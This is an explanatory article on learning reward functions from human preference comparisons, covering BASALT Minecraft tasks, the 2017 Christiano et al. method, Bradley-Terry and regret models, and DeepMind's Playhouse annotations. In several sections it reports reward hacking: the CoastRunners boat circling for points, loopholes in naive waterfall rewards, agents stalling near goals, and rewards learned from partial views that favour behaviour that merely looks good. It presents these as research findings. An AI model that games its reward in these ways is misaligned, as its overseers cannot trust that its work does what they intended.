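# Learning Reward Functions from Human Preferences in Open-Ended Games and Simulated Worlds

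## Why some tasks in open-ended worlds have no reward to program

Learning a reward function from human preferences is a way to train an artificial agent on a task that people can judge but cannot turn into a formula. People watch recordings of the agent and say which are better. A neural network learns to predict their judgments, and the agent then trains using those predictions as its reward.

Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up and rebuild a landscape made of blocks, is a natural place to study the method. Players choose their own goals. Some mine for diamonds, some breed animals, and some spend weeks building a cathedral. They would all understand a request to "build a beautiful waterfall", but nothing in the game's code measures beauty.

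### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, in a loop that runs many times a second. The agent receives an observation, which in Minecraft is usually the picture on the player's screen. Its policy, the rule for choosing an action from an observation, selects a combination of key presses and mouse movements. The game moves forward one step, and a program called the reward function gives that step a number. The total for an episode of T steps is R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, and training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high totals more likely.

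Making a diamond pickaxe, a tool at the end of a long chain of other items, is a Minecraft task with a workable reward. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make one. The agent takes 20 actions a second, and if it attacks a tree trunk for 60 steps in a row, the wood breaks and yields a log. The reward function gives a reward when a new item from its list appears in the inventory, so the agent is rewarded for the log, and the policy shifts towards attacking when a tree fills the screen. Planks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, stone, iron and diamond each bring a reward in the same way, with larger rewards near the end of the chain.

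A policy that acted at random would break that trunk about once in 2⁶⁰ (more than a quintillion) attempts. Baker and colleagues therefore started from a policy that had already learned from videos of human play. After about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes of reinforcement learning, it crafted the pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of its attempts. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to make an iron pickaxe without any reward. The agent learned by following short videos that a generative model produced as plans.

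A diamond pickaxe is hard to make, but the reward for making one is easy to program because a few lines of code can check whether the pickaxe is in the inventory.

### What makes a world open-ended

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, announced BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, to collect tasks for which nobody could write a reward function. It consists of four Minecraft tasks, each with a short description in English and no reward function, and human judges compare videos of the results. In a newsletter that year, the lead organiser, Rohin Shah, wrote that a reward function for such tasks should be hard to write and that the agent should have many other goals it could have pursued in the same environment.

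An open-ended environment is a world in which an agent could pursue many different goals and none is built in as the objective. Pong is not open-ended, because a player who does not hit the ball back loses, and there is little else to do. An algorithm meant to learn the goal from people can therefore do well at Pong while learning almost nothing from them.

The competition proposal cites two results in which the environment itself helped agents make progress without a reward written for the task. In many Atari games a wrong move kills the player or leaves it stuck, so agents trained only to seek novelty still tend to reach high scores. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a learning algorithm that received the same reward at every step reached about a third of expert performance, because staying up longer increases both the total reward and the true score. A Minecraft meadow has no comparable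 feature that would lead an agent to build a house.

Agents are awkward to test as well as to train on tasks without a programmable reward. Any program that could grade the finished work could also serve as the reward function, as Shah points out, so people have to do the grading.

How hard a reward is to program depends partly on the competition's rules. BASALT forbids entrants to read the simulator's internal state, such as the blocks around the player or the distance to a tree, because the real world offers no such readout. When a reader suggested that automatic checks could handle parts of a task, Shah agreed that this was possible in Minecraft but said the organisers had deliberately looked for tasks where it was not. Rewards for many other goals in the game can be programmed. *MineExplorer* (2026), a benchmark of exploration tasks in Minecraft, uses hand-written milestones, and human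 raters who watched one model's runs broadly agreed with them. On a five-point scale, the raters gave an average close to 4 when the agent had met every milestone and below 3 when it had met none. This is decent evidence that programmed checks can track progress when the goal is to reach or find something, but it is little guide to tasks whose goal is to make something good.

### Trying to write the reward for a waterfall

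In the original version of the waterfall task, the agent starts in the mountains with two buckets of water, a stone pickaxe, a shovel and 20 blocks of cobblestone. According to the competition's task page, AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall*, the agent should build "a beautiful waterfall" and then move to take "a scenic picture" of it. Throwing a snowball counts as taking the picture. To program a reward for this task, someone would need to write code that judges whether the waterfall is beautiful and the picture scenic.

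The simplest reward for making a waterfall in Minecraft, one point each time the agent empties a water bucket, can be earned without making one. Pouring water is the action that creates a waterfall, but a player can also scoop the water up and pour it out again. The best policy under this reward is to stand on flat ground and repeat those two actions until time runs out.

The programmer could reward only the picture, giving one point if falling water is in view when the agent throws the snowball. But Minecraft's mountains already have waterfalls, so the agent can get the point by walking up to one and throwing the snowball, with both buckets still full. Similar behaviour appeared even without a reward. Shah and colleagues reported in the proposal that the organisers' baseline, a policy that copied human players, learned to go near waterfalls but did not typically create them.

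Requiring both an emptied bucket and falling water in the final view closes those gaps, but an agent can then earn the full reward with minimal effort by tipping a bucket over the nearest ledge, looking down at a strip of water on bare dirt, and stopping. Human judges have seen similar work from GoUp, the winning entry in the 2022 competition. It made waterfalls at roughly the human rate, but Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, found that it did poorly on everything else the judges considered, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture.

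The remaining requirement is beauty, which the programmer can reward only through things a program can measure. If the reward is the height of the fall, the agent makes a thin stream down the tallest, barest cliff. If it is the share of the picture that shows water, the agent takes the picture right up against the falls or floods the hillside, since two buckets of water are enough for an endless supply. With a bonus for standing further back, it moves so far away that the waterfall is only a few pixels. The programmer could add a cap and a list of exceptions to each term, but each exception would need its own program to recognise from pixels alone what the agent had built. A reader of Shah's newsletter wondered whether a waterfall is more beautiful if there is a cave behind it. A programmer would have to settle that question and many others like it before training began, while a person shown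 two pictures can simply pick one.

A program might be able to answer the two yes-or-no questions on the form that Milani and colleagues gave their judges, which were whether the player created a waterfall and whether the video ended with that waterfall in view. But for location and picture, the judges only chose which of two players did better. The researchers also tracked simple counts, such as right mouse clicks as a rough measure of blocks placed, but warned against training on them because an agent could easily exploit them.

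### The CoastRunners boat race

Loopholes like these also appear in games that have a score. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race and used it as the reward.

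The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit. It turned in a wide circle, timing its movement to knock the targets over just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

The learning algorithm had worked as intended, but the reward was flawed. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best overall, unless they are potential-based. In potential-based shaping, the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ measures how promising a state is and γ is the discount on future reward. With γ = 1, the bonuses around any closed loop sum to zero. If Φ were the distance covered along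 the course, a circling boat would lose on the way back whatever bonus it had gained on the way out.

This repair protects a true reward that somebody can already state, such as the time at which the boat crosses the finishing line, but nobody can state one for the waterfall. Shah and colleagues see a deeper problem, which is that training treats a reward function as the definition of the best behaviour in every possible situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, about what the designer wants. Human judgments are more evidence of the same kind. OpenAI's post suggested that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles, although an agent can also exploit a reward that a network has learned from people.

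### The four BASALT tasks

The limits and restrictions below come from the documentation for MineRL, the software that provides the environments. The human times are the average lengths of the recordings that Milani and colleagues released.

| Task | What the agent must do | Time limit | Average human time | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Explore from a plain, enter a cave, end the episode there | 3 minutes (3,600 steps) | 60 seconds | No digging down from the surface |
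| MakeWaterfall | Make a beautiful waterfall in the mountains and end the episode with a good view of it | 5 minutes (6,000 steps) | 84 seconds | None |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen with a gate next to a village house, holding at least two animals of one kind | 5 minutes (6,000 steps) | 119 seconds | No other kind of animal in the pen; no harm to villagers or existing structures |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place, then turn slowly to show walls and roof | 12 minutes (14,400 steps) | 391 seconds | No damage to the village |

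This is the later version of the tasks, in which the agent has one bucket of water instead of two and ends the episode with the escape key instead of a snowball.

Finding a cave is the task closest to something a program could check, but the organisers still had to ban digging, because an agent could otherwise tunnel straight down until it broke into a cave. Building a house is the furthest from it. The description of AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse* gives a spot beside the village path as an example of an appropriate location and leaves the rest to the builder's judgement. Village styles also vary with the landscape, so the agent carries materials for several styles and has to choose among them. The organisers told the people who recorded this task that they preferred slight deviations to an exact copy of a neighbouring house.

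The clauses about harm are just as hard to program. The instructions that Milani and colleagues reprint give three examples of harming the village: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. Under the same instructions, a player may need to reshape the ground to make room. A player can therefore level a bank of earth but not dig up a wheat field, though both involve removing blocks near a house. A penalty for harm also wouldn't get an agent to build anything. Milani and colleagues expect an agent that acts at random to score badly on every question except the one about harm.

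### From demonstrations to a learned reward

People can do all four tasks, so one remedy is to record them and train the agent to copy what they do. Each recording, called a demonstration, contains the screen image and the person's key presses and mouse movements at every step. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the action the person took in the same situation. It minimises the sum of −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) over the recordings, where π is the probability the policy gives to the person's action aₜ after observations o₁ to oₜ.

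Behavioural cloning needs no reward, but it weights every action equally. An average-length waterfall recording contains about 1,700 actions, and only a handful of them pour water. A policy can predict nearly all the others correctly and still never empty its bucket. Shah and colleagues attribute their baseline's failure to this imbalance. In their notes on AIcrowd, the organisers recommend comparisons as a next step, once the agent has learned enough from demonstrations for its behaviour to be worth comparing.

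Learning from preferences is a cycle. The agent acts in the world, and the researchers cut recordings of its behaviour into short clips. Annotators compare two clips and say which is better or that they are equal, and each answer is called a preference label. A neural network, the reward model, trains on these labels until it gives a higher total reward to the clips that people preferred. This training usually assumes that the chance of preferring a clip depends on the difference between the two totals. Reinforcement learning then runs as it did for the pickaxe, with the reward model's output in place of the list of items. The new policy behaves in ways that no annotator has yet seen, so the researchers collect fresh clips and repeat the cycle. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a team called NotYourRL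 that built this cycle for all four tasks, though for lack of time a program supplied the labels instead of people. When training ends, the researchers run the agent in new worlds, and people compare the videos.

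## Turning comparisons into a reward function

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this cycle to train agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots while hiding the score from them. Earlier researchers had trained agents from people's comparisons, but on small problems or with hand-designed features. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most methods still use the 2017 formulation and add only ways to reduce the number of labels needed or train the policy better.

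### Three processes running at once

The algorithm maintains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. Three processes run asynchronously.

1. The policy acts in the world. The reward model gives every step a number, r̂(oₜ, aₜ), based on the observation oₜ and the action aₜ, and the policy trains on these numbers by reinforcement learning.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the recordings and sends them to an annotator, who compares them.
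3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the updated version takes over the job of rewarding the policy.

Clips lasted 1 to 2 seconds, or 25 steps in the Atari games. The annotator pressed an arrow key to give one of four answers: left, right, equal, or cannot compare. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average. The program discarded the clip pairs that the annotator could not compare and stored each remaining answer as a pair of numbers μ = (μ₁, μ₂), which was (1, 0) for left, (0, 1) for right, and (½, ½) for equal.

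The earliest clips, which show a policy acting at random, supplied a quarter of all comparisons in the robot tasks and the first 500 in Atari. In Atari, the researchers also trained the reward model on these labels before the policy began to learn, because a policy that follows an untrained reward model can settle permanently into bad behaviour. After that they asked for labels less and less often; collecting every label at the start worked badly. In the robot tasks, the rate had halved after two million frames, which left some comparisons for skilled behaviour that the early clips could not show.

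The reward model changes during training, so the same behaviour can earn different rewards at different times. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from recent play and cope fairly well with changing rewards. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) later used an algorithm that learns from stored experience. They stored this experience without rewards and used the current reward model to calculate them each time the algorithm learned from it.

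### From an answer to a training signal

A label concerns a whole clip, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step. An assumption about how people choose connects the two. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the reward model's outputs over the two clips. The chance that a person prefers clip 1 is then

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use the same idea to turn the difference between two players' ratings into the chance that one will beat the other.

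The reward model trains to make people's actual answers as probable as possible. For each comparison it has a cross-entropy loss,

loss = −[μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P)],

and training lowers the sum of these losses over all the labels.

Suppose the reward model's totals for two clips are 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 73 per cent. If the person prefers the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. If the person answers "equal", the loss is the average of the two, 0.81, which training can reduce to 0.69 by making the totals equal.

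The derivative of the loss with respect to R₁ is P − μ₁. In the example, an answer that agrees with the prediction pushes the totals apart with a strength of 0.27, and one that contradicts it pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.73. Every step in a clip gets the same push. If the winning clip shows 24 steps of walking and one of pouring water, a single label raises the reward for walking as much as for pouring. The reward model can separate the two only over many comparisons, in which walking also appears in losing clips.

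### Small datasets and careless answers

A neural network can memorise a few hundred labels without learning anything general from them. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the labels, and averaged their outputs, which partly cancelled out mistakes peculiar to one model. They also used disagreement between the models to help choose which clips to show next.

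For each model, the researchers held back about 37 per cent of the labels to check how well it predicted answers it had not trained on. They also penalised large weights in the network, a technique called regularisation, and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio is a sign that the model is memorising the training labels and that the penalty should be stronger, while a lower one suggests that the penalty is preventing the model from learning what it could.

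People also press the wrong key sometimes, even when the two totals are very different, but the plain formula then treats the opposite answer as almost impossible. The researchers assumed that annotators answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the prediction from P to 0.9P + 0.05. This lowers the 73 per cent in the example only to 71 per cent, but the effect is much greater when the totals are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the annotator picks the lower one, the loss is 10 under the plain formula and 3 under the adjusted one, so a few slips distort the reward model less.

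### Why the scale and zero point are arbitrary

Comparisons give information only about differences in total reward. If the reward model added 0.1 to the reward for every step, the totals for the two 25-step clips in the example would rise from 1.2 and 0.2 to 3.7 and 2.7, but the difference would still be 1 and the prediction still 73 per cent. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale.

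The scale is arbitrary for another reason. Doubling every reward would change the prediction from 73 to 88 per cent, so the labels fit some reward sizes better than others, but the best size depends on how consistently people answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the difference in reward by a factor β, which is large for consistent judges and small for erratic ones. Only the product of β and the reward affects the answers, so a consistent judge with small rewards can give the same labels as an erratic judge with large ones. If annotators never contradict the ranking, the plain loss keeps falling as the rewards grow, and only regularisation limits them.

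Reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of rewards, so Christiano and colleagues normalised the reward model's outputs to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, which was 1 in the robot tasks and 0.05 in Atari. Ibarz and colleagues renormalised the outputs every 100,000 steps and found the scale important for stable training.

Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group all the reward functions that would produce the same data and examine whether they also lead to the same best policy. They can when the data are comparisons. As Lang and colleagues restate the result, if a judge sees everything, follows the formula and compares every possible pair of episodes of a fixed length, the answers determine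 each episode's total reward up to an added constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

Comparing clips of equal length is not enough when episodes vary in length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to every reward leaves all comparisons between equally long clips unchanged, but the agent now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing endings that depended on the agent's behaviour, mainly because such endings reveal part of the task, as they do for the Hopper robot that learned to stay up from a constant reward.

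In the BASALT tasks, the agent decides when to end its episode. Humans take an average of about 1,700 of the 6,000 allowed steps to make a waterfall. If the learned reward is too high by 0.01 per step, an agent that finishes in that time and then waits until the step limit collects an extra 43 points. If the reward is too low, the agent gains by quitting early. Setting the average reward to zero doesn't solve this, because the labels don't show that the average step should have zero reward.

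Some inconsistency in the answers is useful. Knox and colleagues imagine a choice between a safe action worth 0 points and a gamble that is equally likely to win some points or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 points but not if it is 9. In both cases, an annotator who always picks the better outcome would rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. Researchers can infer the size of the gaps only from how often people pick the worse outcome.

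### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues mostly tested the algorithm on tasks that have a score. They hid the score from the agents learning from human comparisons and used it to measure how well those agents did. Eight of the tasks were robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and people made 700 comparisons for each. The researchers also trained some agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a synthetic annotator, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher score, and others directly on the score.

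In all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 labels performed almost as well as agents trained on the score, although their training was less stable. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better. The instructions had told people to prioritize standing upright, which helped the robot learn.

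With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the score. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model had learned to reward whatever usually comes before success, which guides the agent earlier. In the published version, they added that the scale of the rewards or their bonus for varied actions might explain the difference instead.

Atari was harder. People made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games, and the researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model could not use it.

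| Game | Result compared with training on the score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 synthetic labels |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Close in the end with synthetic labels, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Substantial progress with synthetic labels, but never equal |
| Enduro | Difficult with synthetic labels, but better than the score with human ones |

Agents trained on human labels usually did as well as those trained on synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from. But in Q*bert, agents trained on human labels never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

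The experiments with people took 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time. An Atari agent played for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours, and the 5,500 pairs of clips showed about five of those hours. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost $36 at the US minimum wage and that computing for a run would cost $25.

They then trained behaviours they had no score for. Hopper learned to do one backflip after another and land upright, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

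The Atari and robot results are good evidence that a reward model can recover a goal from few labels, although each result from human labels comes from a single training run. The backflip is weaker evidence about tasks like the waterfall. The researchers gave the labels and judged the videos themselves. The simulator also supplies the robot's rotation and height as numbers, so a hand-written reward could come close to producing a backflip, whereas a reward model for the waterfall has to judge beauty from pixels.

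### Do people judge a clip by its total reward?

The Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues used it, assumes that people tend to prefer the clip in which more reward occurs. Knox and colleagues call this the partial-return model and describe two clips of a car for which it seems wrong. In one, the car is racing towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. Only the scraped car has lost any reward, so the formula predicts that people will tend to prefer the clip of the car heading for the wall, whereas Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the clip of the scraped car.

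They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. Let V\*(s) be the highest total reward that an agent could still collect from situation s. In a world without chance events, the regret of a clip with total reward R is

regret = V\*(start) − [R + V\*(end)],

and the chance of preferring clip 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁))).

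Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and loses 1 point per step, so V\*(start) is −5. A clip of two steps towards the goal has a total reward of −2 and ends where V\* is −3, so its regret is zero. A clip of two steps away from the goal also has a total reward of −2, but it ends where V\* is −7, so its regret is 4. The partial-return model gives each clip a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives the first clip a 98 per cent chance.

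Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The clips showed a delivery van on a grid of 100 squares, and participants had first learned what each event in the game was worth. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57 and 54 per cent for the answers people actually gave. The difference is small, but the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often when agents learned from roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, though both models always did with about 180 or more.

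The regret model is hard to use in a large world. To fit it, a program must estimate the best achievable total reward every time the reward model changes. That is manageable on a grid of 100 squares, but in Minecraft it would mean finding near-perfect play for each new version of the reward. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) also object in *SP3O* that people may not know what perfect play is. They suggest that people judge a clip by its reward plus a rough estimate of how well the same agent would carry on after the clip ends. An annotator who watches an agent lay the first wall of a house can make that estimate without knowing how to build the best possible house.

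Another approach is to change how people answer. Christiano and colleagues had already told their annotators to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which is close to an instruction to follow the partial-return model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught groups of ten people to calculate either partial return or regret. Each group's answers then fitted the model it had learned better than an untrained group's did. Rewording the question had weaker effects. When people learned about regret in one game and then labelled another, the effect of training disappeared, possibly because they were tired. A better fit didn't guarantee a better reward function, since labels from people taught partial return led to comparatively poor policies.

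### When progress looks like reward

If people prefer clips that show progress and the algorithm treats their answers as comparisons of summed reward, the reward model learns to give reward for being on the way to the goal. Christiano and colleagues thought this helped the agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how it can go wrong. They use the bootstrapped-return model from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), in which people judge a clip by R + V\*(end), the reward in the clip plus the reward they expect afterwards. If each clip is a single step and both start in the same place, they differ only in where they end. Minimizing the standard loss then makes the learned reward for each situation equal to V\*, apart from a constant.

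Potential-based shaping helps explain the danger. A bonus of V\*(s′) − V\*(s) for moving from s to s′ would be harmless, because it sums to zero around any closed loop. A bonus of V\*(s′) alone does not, so the agent collects it again at every step near the goal. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. A Minecraft agent with the same kind of reward might stand at the edge of a cliff with a full bucket and never pour it.

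Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and V\*, and Marklund and colleagues show that a small share of V\* can be enough to mislead the agent. In their example, an agent loses 1 point in a situation it passes through on the way to a goal worth 20, and then has a long wait before it can try again. If the wait averages 100 steps, going for the goal earns about 0.19 points a step. If the reward model mistakenly gives the halfway situation 1 point, the agent can stop there and collect 1 point a step, although it loses 1 point a step under the true reward.

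Regret-based answers cause less trouble in theory. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the effects of treating them as ordinary rewards. In a world without chance events, the regret of a single step is −[r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)], so its negative is the true reward plus a shaping bonus. If this quantity is learned exactly, it leads to the same best policy. But learned values contain errors, and if the errors around a loop add up to more than the true penalty for completing it, the agent gets more learned reward by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Marklund and colleagues note that agents in that study did poorly when the learned values were only approximate.

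### Whether rewards add up

A sum over frames ignores the order of events in a clip, but it can still capture some judgments about the clip as a whole. Under the 2017 instructions, a robot arm that spends half the clip near its target and half far away is worse than one that stays at a middling distance throughout. A sum can match that judgment if the penalty grows faster than the distance. But a sum gives the same total to a clip that ends on a fine view of a waterfall and to the same frames in reverse, even though the BASALT judges care which view comes last.

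*Preference Transformer* (2023) replaces the plain sum of rewards with a weighted sum. A network takes the whole clip as input and assigns each step an importance weight and a reward that can depend on earlier steps. Agents trained with reward models learned from real people's comparisons solved navigation, locomotion and robot-arm tasks. The weights were larger at critical events in the clips.

Even when the sum is right, the labels give little information about how it divides among the steps. A total of 1.2 over 25 steps could be 0.048 at every step or a single 1.2 at the moment the water falls. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about comparisons in general and also asks people to record the reasons for their choice. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that existing methods perform worse because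 they fit rewards to whole clips but train the policy on single steps. Their method updates the policy from the values of whole clips and outperformed existing methods on simulated robots.

### What one input can show

In the Atari experiments, the reward model took the last four frames as input, which is enough to show which way a ball is moving. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that in a partly observed world, the reward may depend on everything the agent has seen so far. They suggested handling this with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

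In Minecraft, falling water looks the same whether the agent poured it or found it, and a picture of a finished animal pen does not show that the agent hit a villager a minute earlier. Giving the reward model a longer memory would not be enough if annotators saw only a two-second clip, because their labels would contain no information about who made the waterfall. Lang and colleagues show that when annotators see only part of what happened, the standard algorithm learns how good the behaviour looks to them. Correcting for what annotators believe about the part they did not see can help, but in some cases even unlimited comparisons do not determine which policy is best.

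Long tasks make it even harder for people to judge clips by total reward. Two seconds of Minecraft is 40 steps, about 2 per cent of an average waterfall recording and 0.5 per cent of an average house-building recording. Most clips that short show walking, digging or turning round, so people can compare them only by guessing where the behaviour is leading. The partial-return model doesn't account for that guess because it counts only the reward within each clip.

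Partial return and regret agree when people compare whole episodes that begin in the same situation, at least in a world without chance events. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole episodes for this reason, and acknowledges that this makes it harder to tell which steps earned the preference. To label one pair of average-length house-building recordings, an annotator would have to watch 13 minutes of video, and the reward model would have to spread that label over more than 15,000 steps.

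## Choosing what people see and what they are asked

A comparison gives useful information only if the two recordings have something in common. In the Atari and robot experiments they always did, because both clips showed the same game or the same robot with the same goal. In an open-ended environment, one recording might show an agent fetching a cup in a kitchen, and another the agent answering questions about the toys in a bedroom. An annotator can judge whether each one went well, but has no sensible way to decide which is better, and arbitrary answers would add noise to the reward model's training data.

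In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) faced this problem in the Playhouse, a simulated house where one player gives instructions or asks questions and another responds. People could often ask for whatever they liked, so each five-minute episode had its own setting, conversation and tasks.

One way around the problem is to start both recordings in identical conditions. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, people compared simulated off-road robots that had the same start, goal and obstacles. Minecraft researchers could similarly load the same mountain twice. In the Playhouse, though, the instructor would have to repeat the whole interaction, and long episodes diverge even from the same start. If one agent fetches a cup and another asks which cup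 the person wants, the two conversations soon have little in common.

### Marking progress within one episode

The Interactive Agents Team asked people to judge moments within a single recording instead. Annotators watched the episode from the agent's viewpoint, with the dialogue alongside, and clicked on moments where the agent moved closer to its current goal or further from it. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, they were to give a positive mark when the agent picked up the duck, when it entered the bedroom and when it placed the duck on the shelf. They were also to give a positive mark when the agent asked a relevant question, and a negative mark when it picked up a different object, knocked things over or answered a question incorrectly.

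Annotators could move back and forth through the recording before clicking. This avoids a difficulty with live feedback. People always react a little late, and it is often unclear whether they are reacting to one moment or a whole sequence (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*).

The team then turned the marks into comparisons. If an annotator made a positive mark between two moments, the later moment counts as the preferred one. If the mark was negative, the earlier moment does. A neural network takes everything the agent has seen and heard up to a given moment and outputs a number U, the utility of the episode so far. For each pair of moments, the loss is

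loss = −ln σ(U(preferred) − U(other)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with utilities in place of the total rewards of two clips. The researchers call it the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model because it compares different times in the same episode. If several marks fall between two moments, the model uses the pair only if all the marks have the same sign. If no marks fall between them, the loss is C × (U(later) − U(earlier))², where C is a constant. This loss penalizes changes in U while nothing notable happens.

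Suppose a person asks the agent to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. The agent picks up the roll at 20 seconds, drops it at 30, picks it up again at 40 and puts it on the bathtub at 60. An annotator marks the drop as negative and the other three events as positive.

| Moments compared | Marks in between | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s and 25 s | One positive | Raises U at 25 s relative to 15 s |
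| 25 s and 35 s | One negative | Raises U at 25 s relative to 35 s |
| 15 s and 35 s | One positive, one negative | None |
| 35 s and 65 s | Two positive | Raises U at 65 s relative to 35 s |

A single recording with a few marks therefore provides many comparisons, and the annotator never has to compare unrelated interactions, such as one involving a tissue roll and a conversation about toys.

### Rewarding the change in utility

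The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, rₜ = U(t + 1) − U(t). The rewards over an episode add up to U(end) − U(start) because the intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping without a discount.

Suppose U is 0 when the roll is on the floor, 1 when the agent is holding it and 2 when it is on the bathtub. Picking up the roll earns 1 point and dropping it loses 1, so an agent that does each ten times earns 10 − 10 = 0. An agent that picks it up once and puts it on the bathtub earns 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that stands still holding the roll earns nothing more, so it has no reason to stop partway the way the agent in Montezuma's Revenge stopped on its ladder.

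The cancellation is exact only if future rewards count as much as immediate ones, but the team used a discount of 0.96 per step. If the agent drops the roll ten steps after picking it up, the 1-point loss is worth only 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.66 points, at the time of the pick-up, so the round trip is worth 0.34 points instead of zero. Repeating it forever at that pace is worth 0.60 points. The discount therefore weakens the protection, but the loop is still worth less than the 1 point for picking up the roll and keeping it.

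The example also assumes that U returns to 0 when the roll is back on the floor. No label directly requires this, because the model discards pairs such as 15 and 35 seconds, which have both positive and negative marks between them. The network has a memory, so it could give the same scene a higher value the second time. The protection therefore depends on the network learning that a roll on the floor is worth about the same each time.

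### Five million marks and a replayed instructor

The team began with an agent trained by behavioural cloning on recordings of two people playing together. People then gave this agent instructions, and in some sessions a second person took control whenever the agent was failing, finished the task and handed control back. Annotators made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. The episodes total more than 30,000 hours, compared with about five hours of clips for an Atari game in the 2017 experiments.

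The researchers also made artificial examples of bad behaviour. In about a third of the episodes, they replaced the person's instruction with one from another episode or the agent's speech with an unrelated remark. For example, if the agent correctly fetches a cup but the instruction is changed to "count the chairs", the episode becomes an example of failure. This teaches the reward model to check the behaviour against the instruction, and it takes no annotation time.

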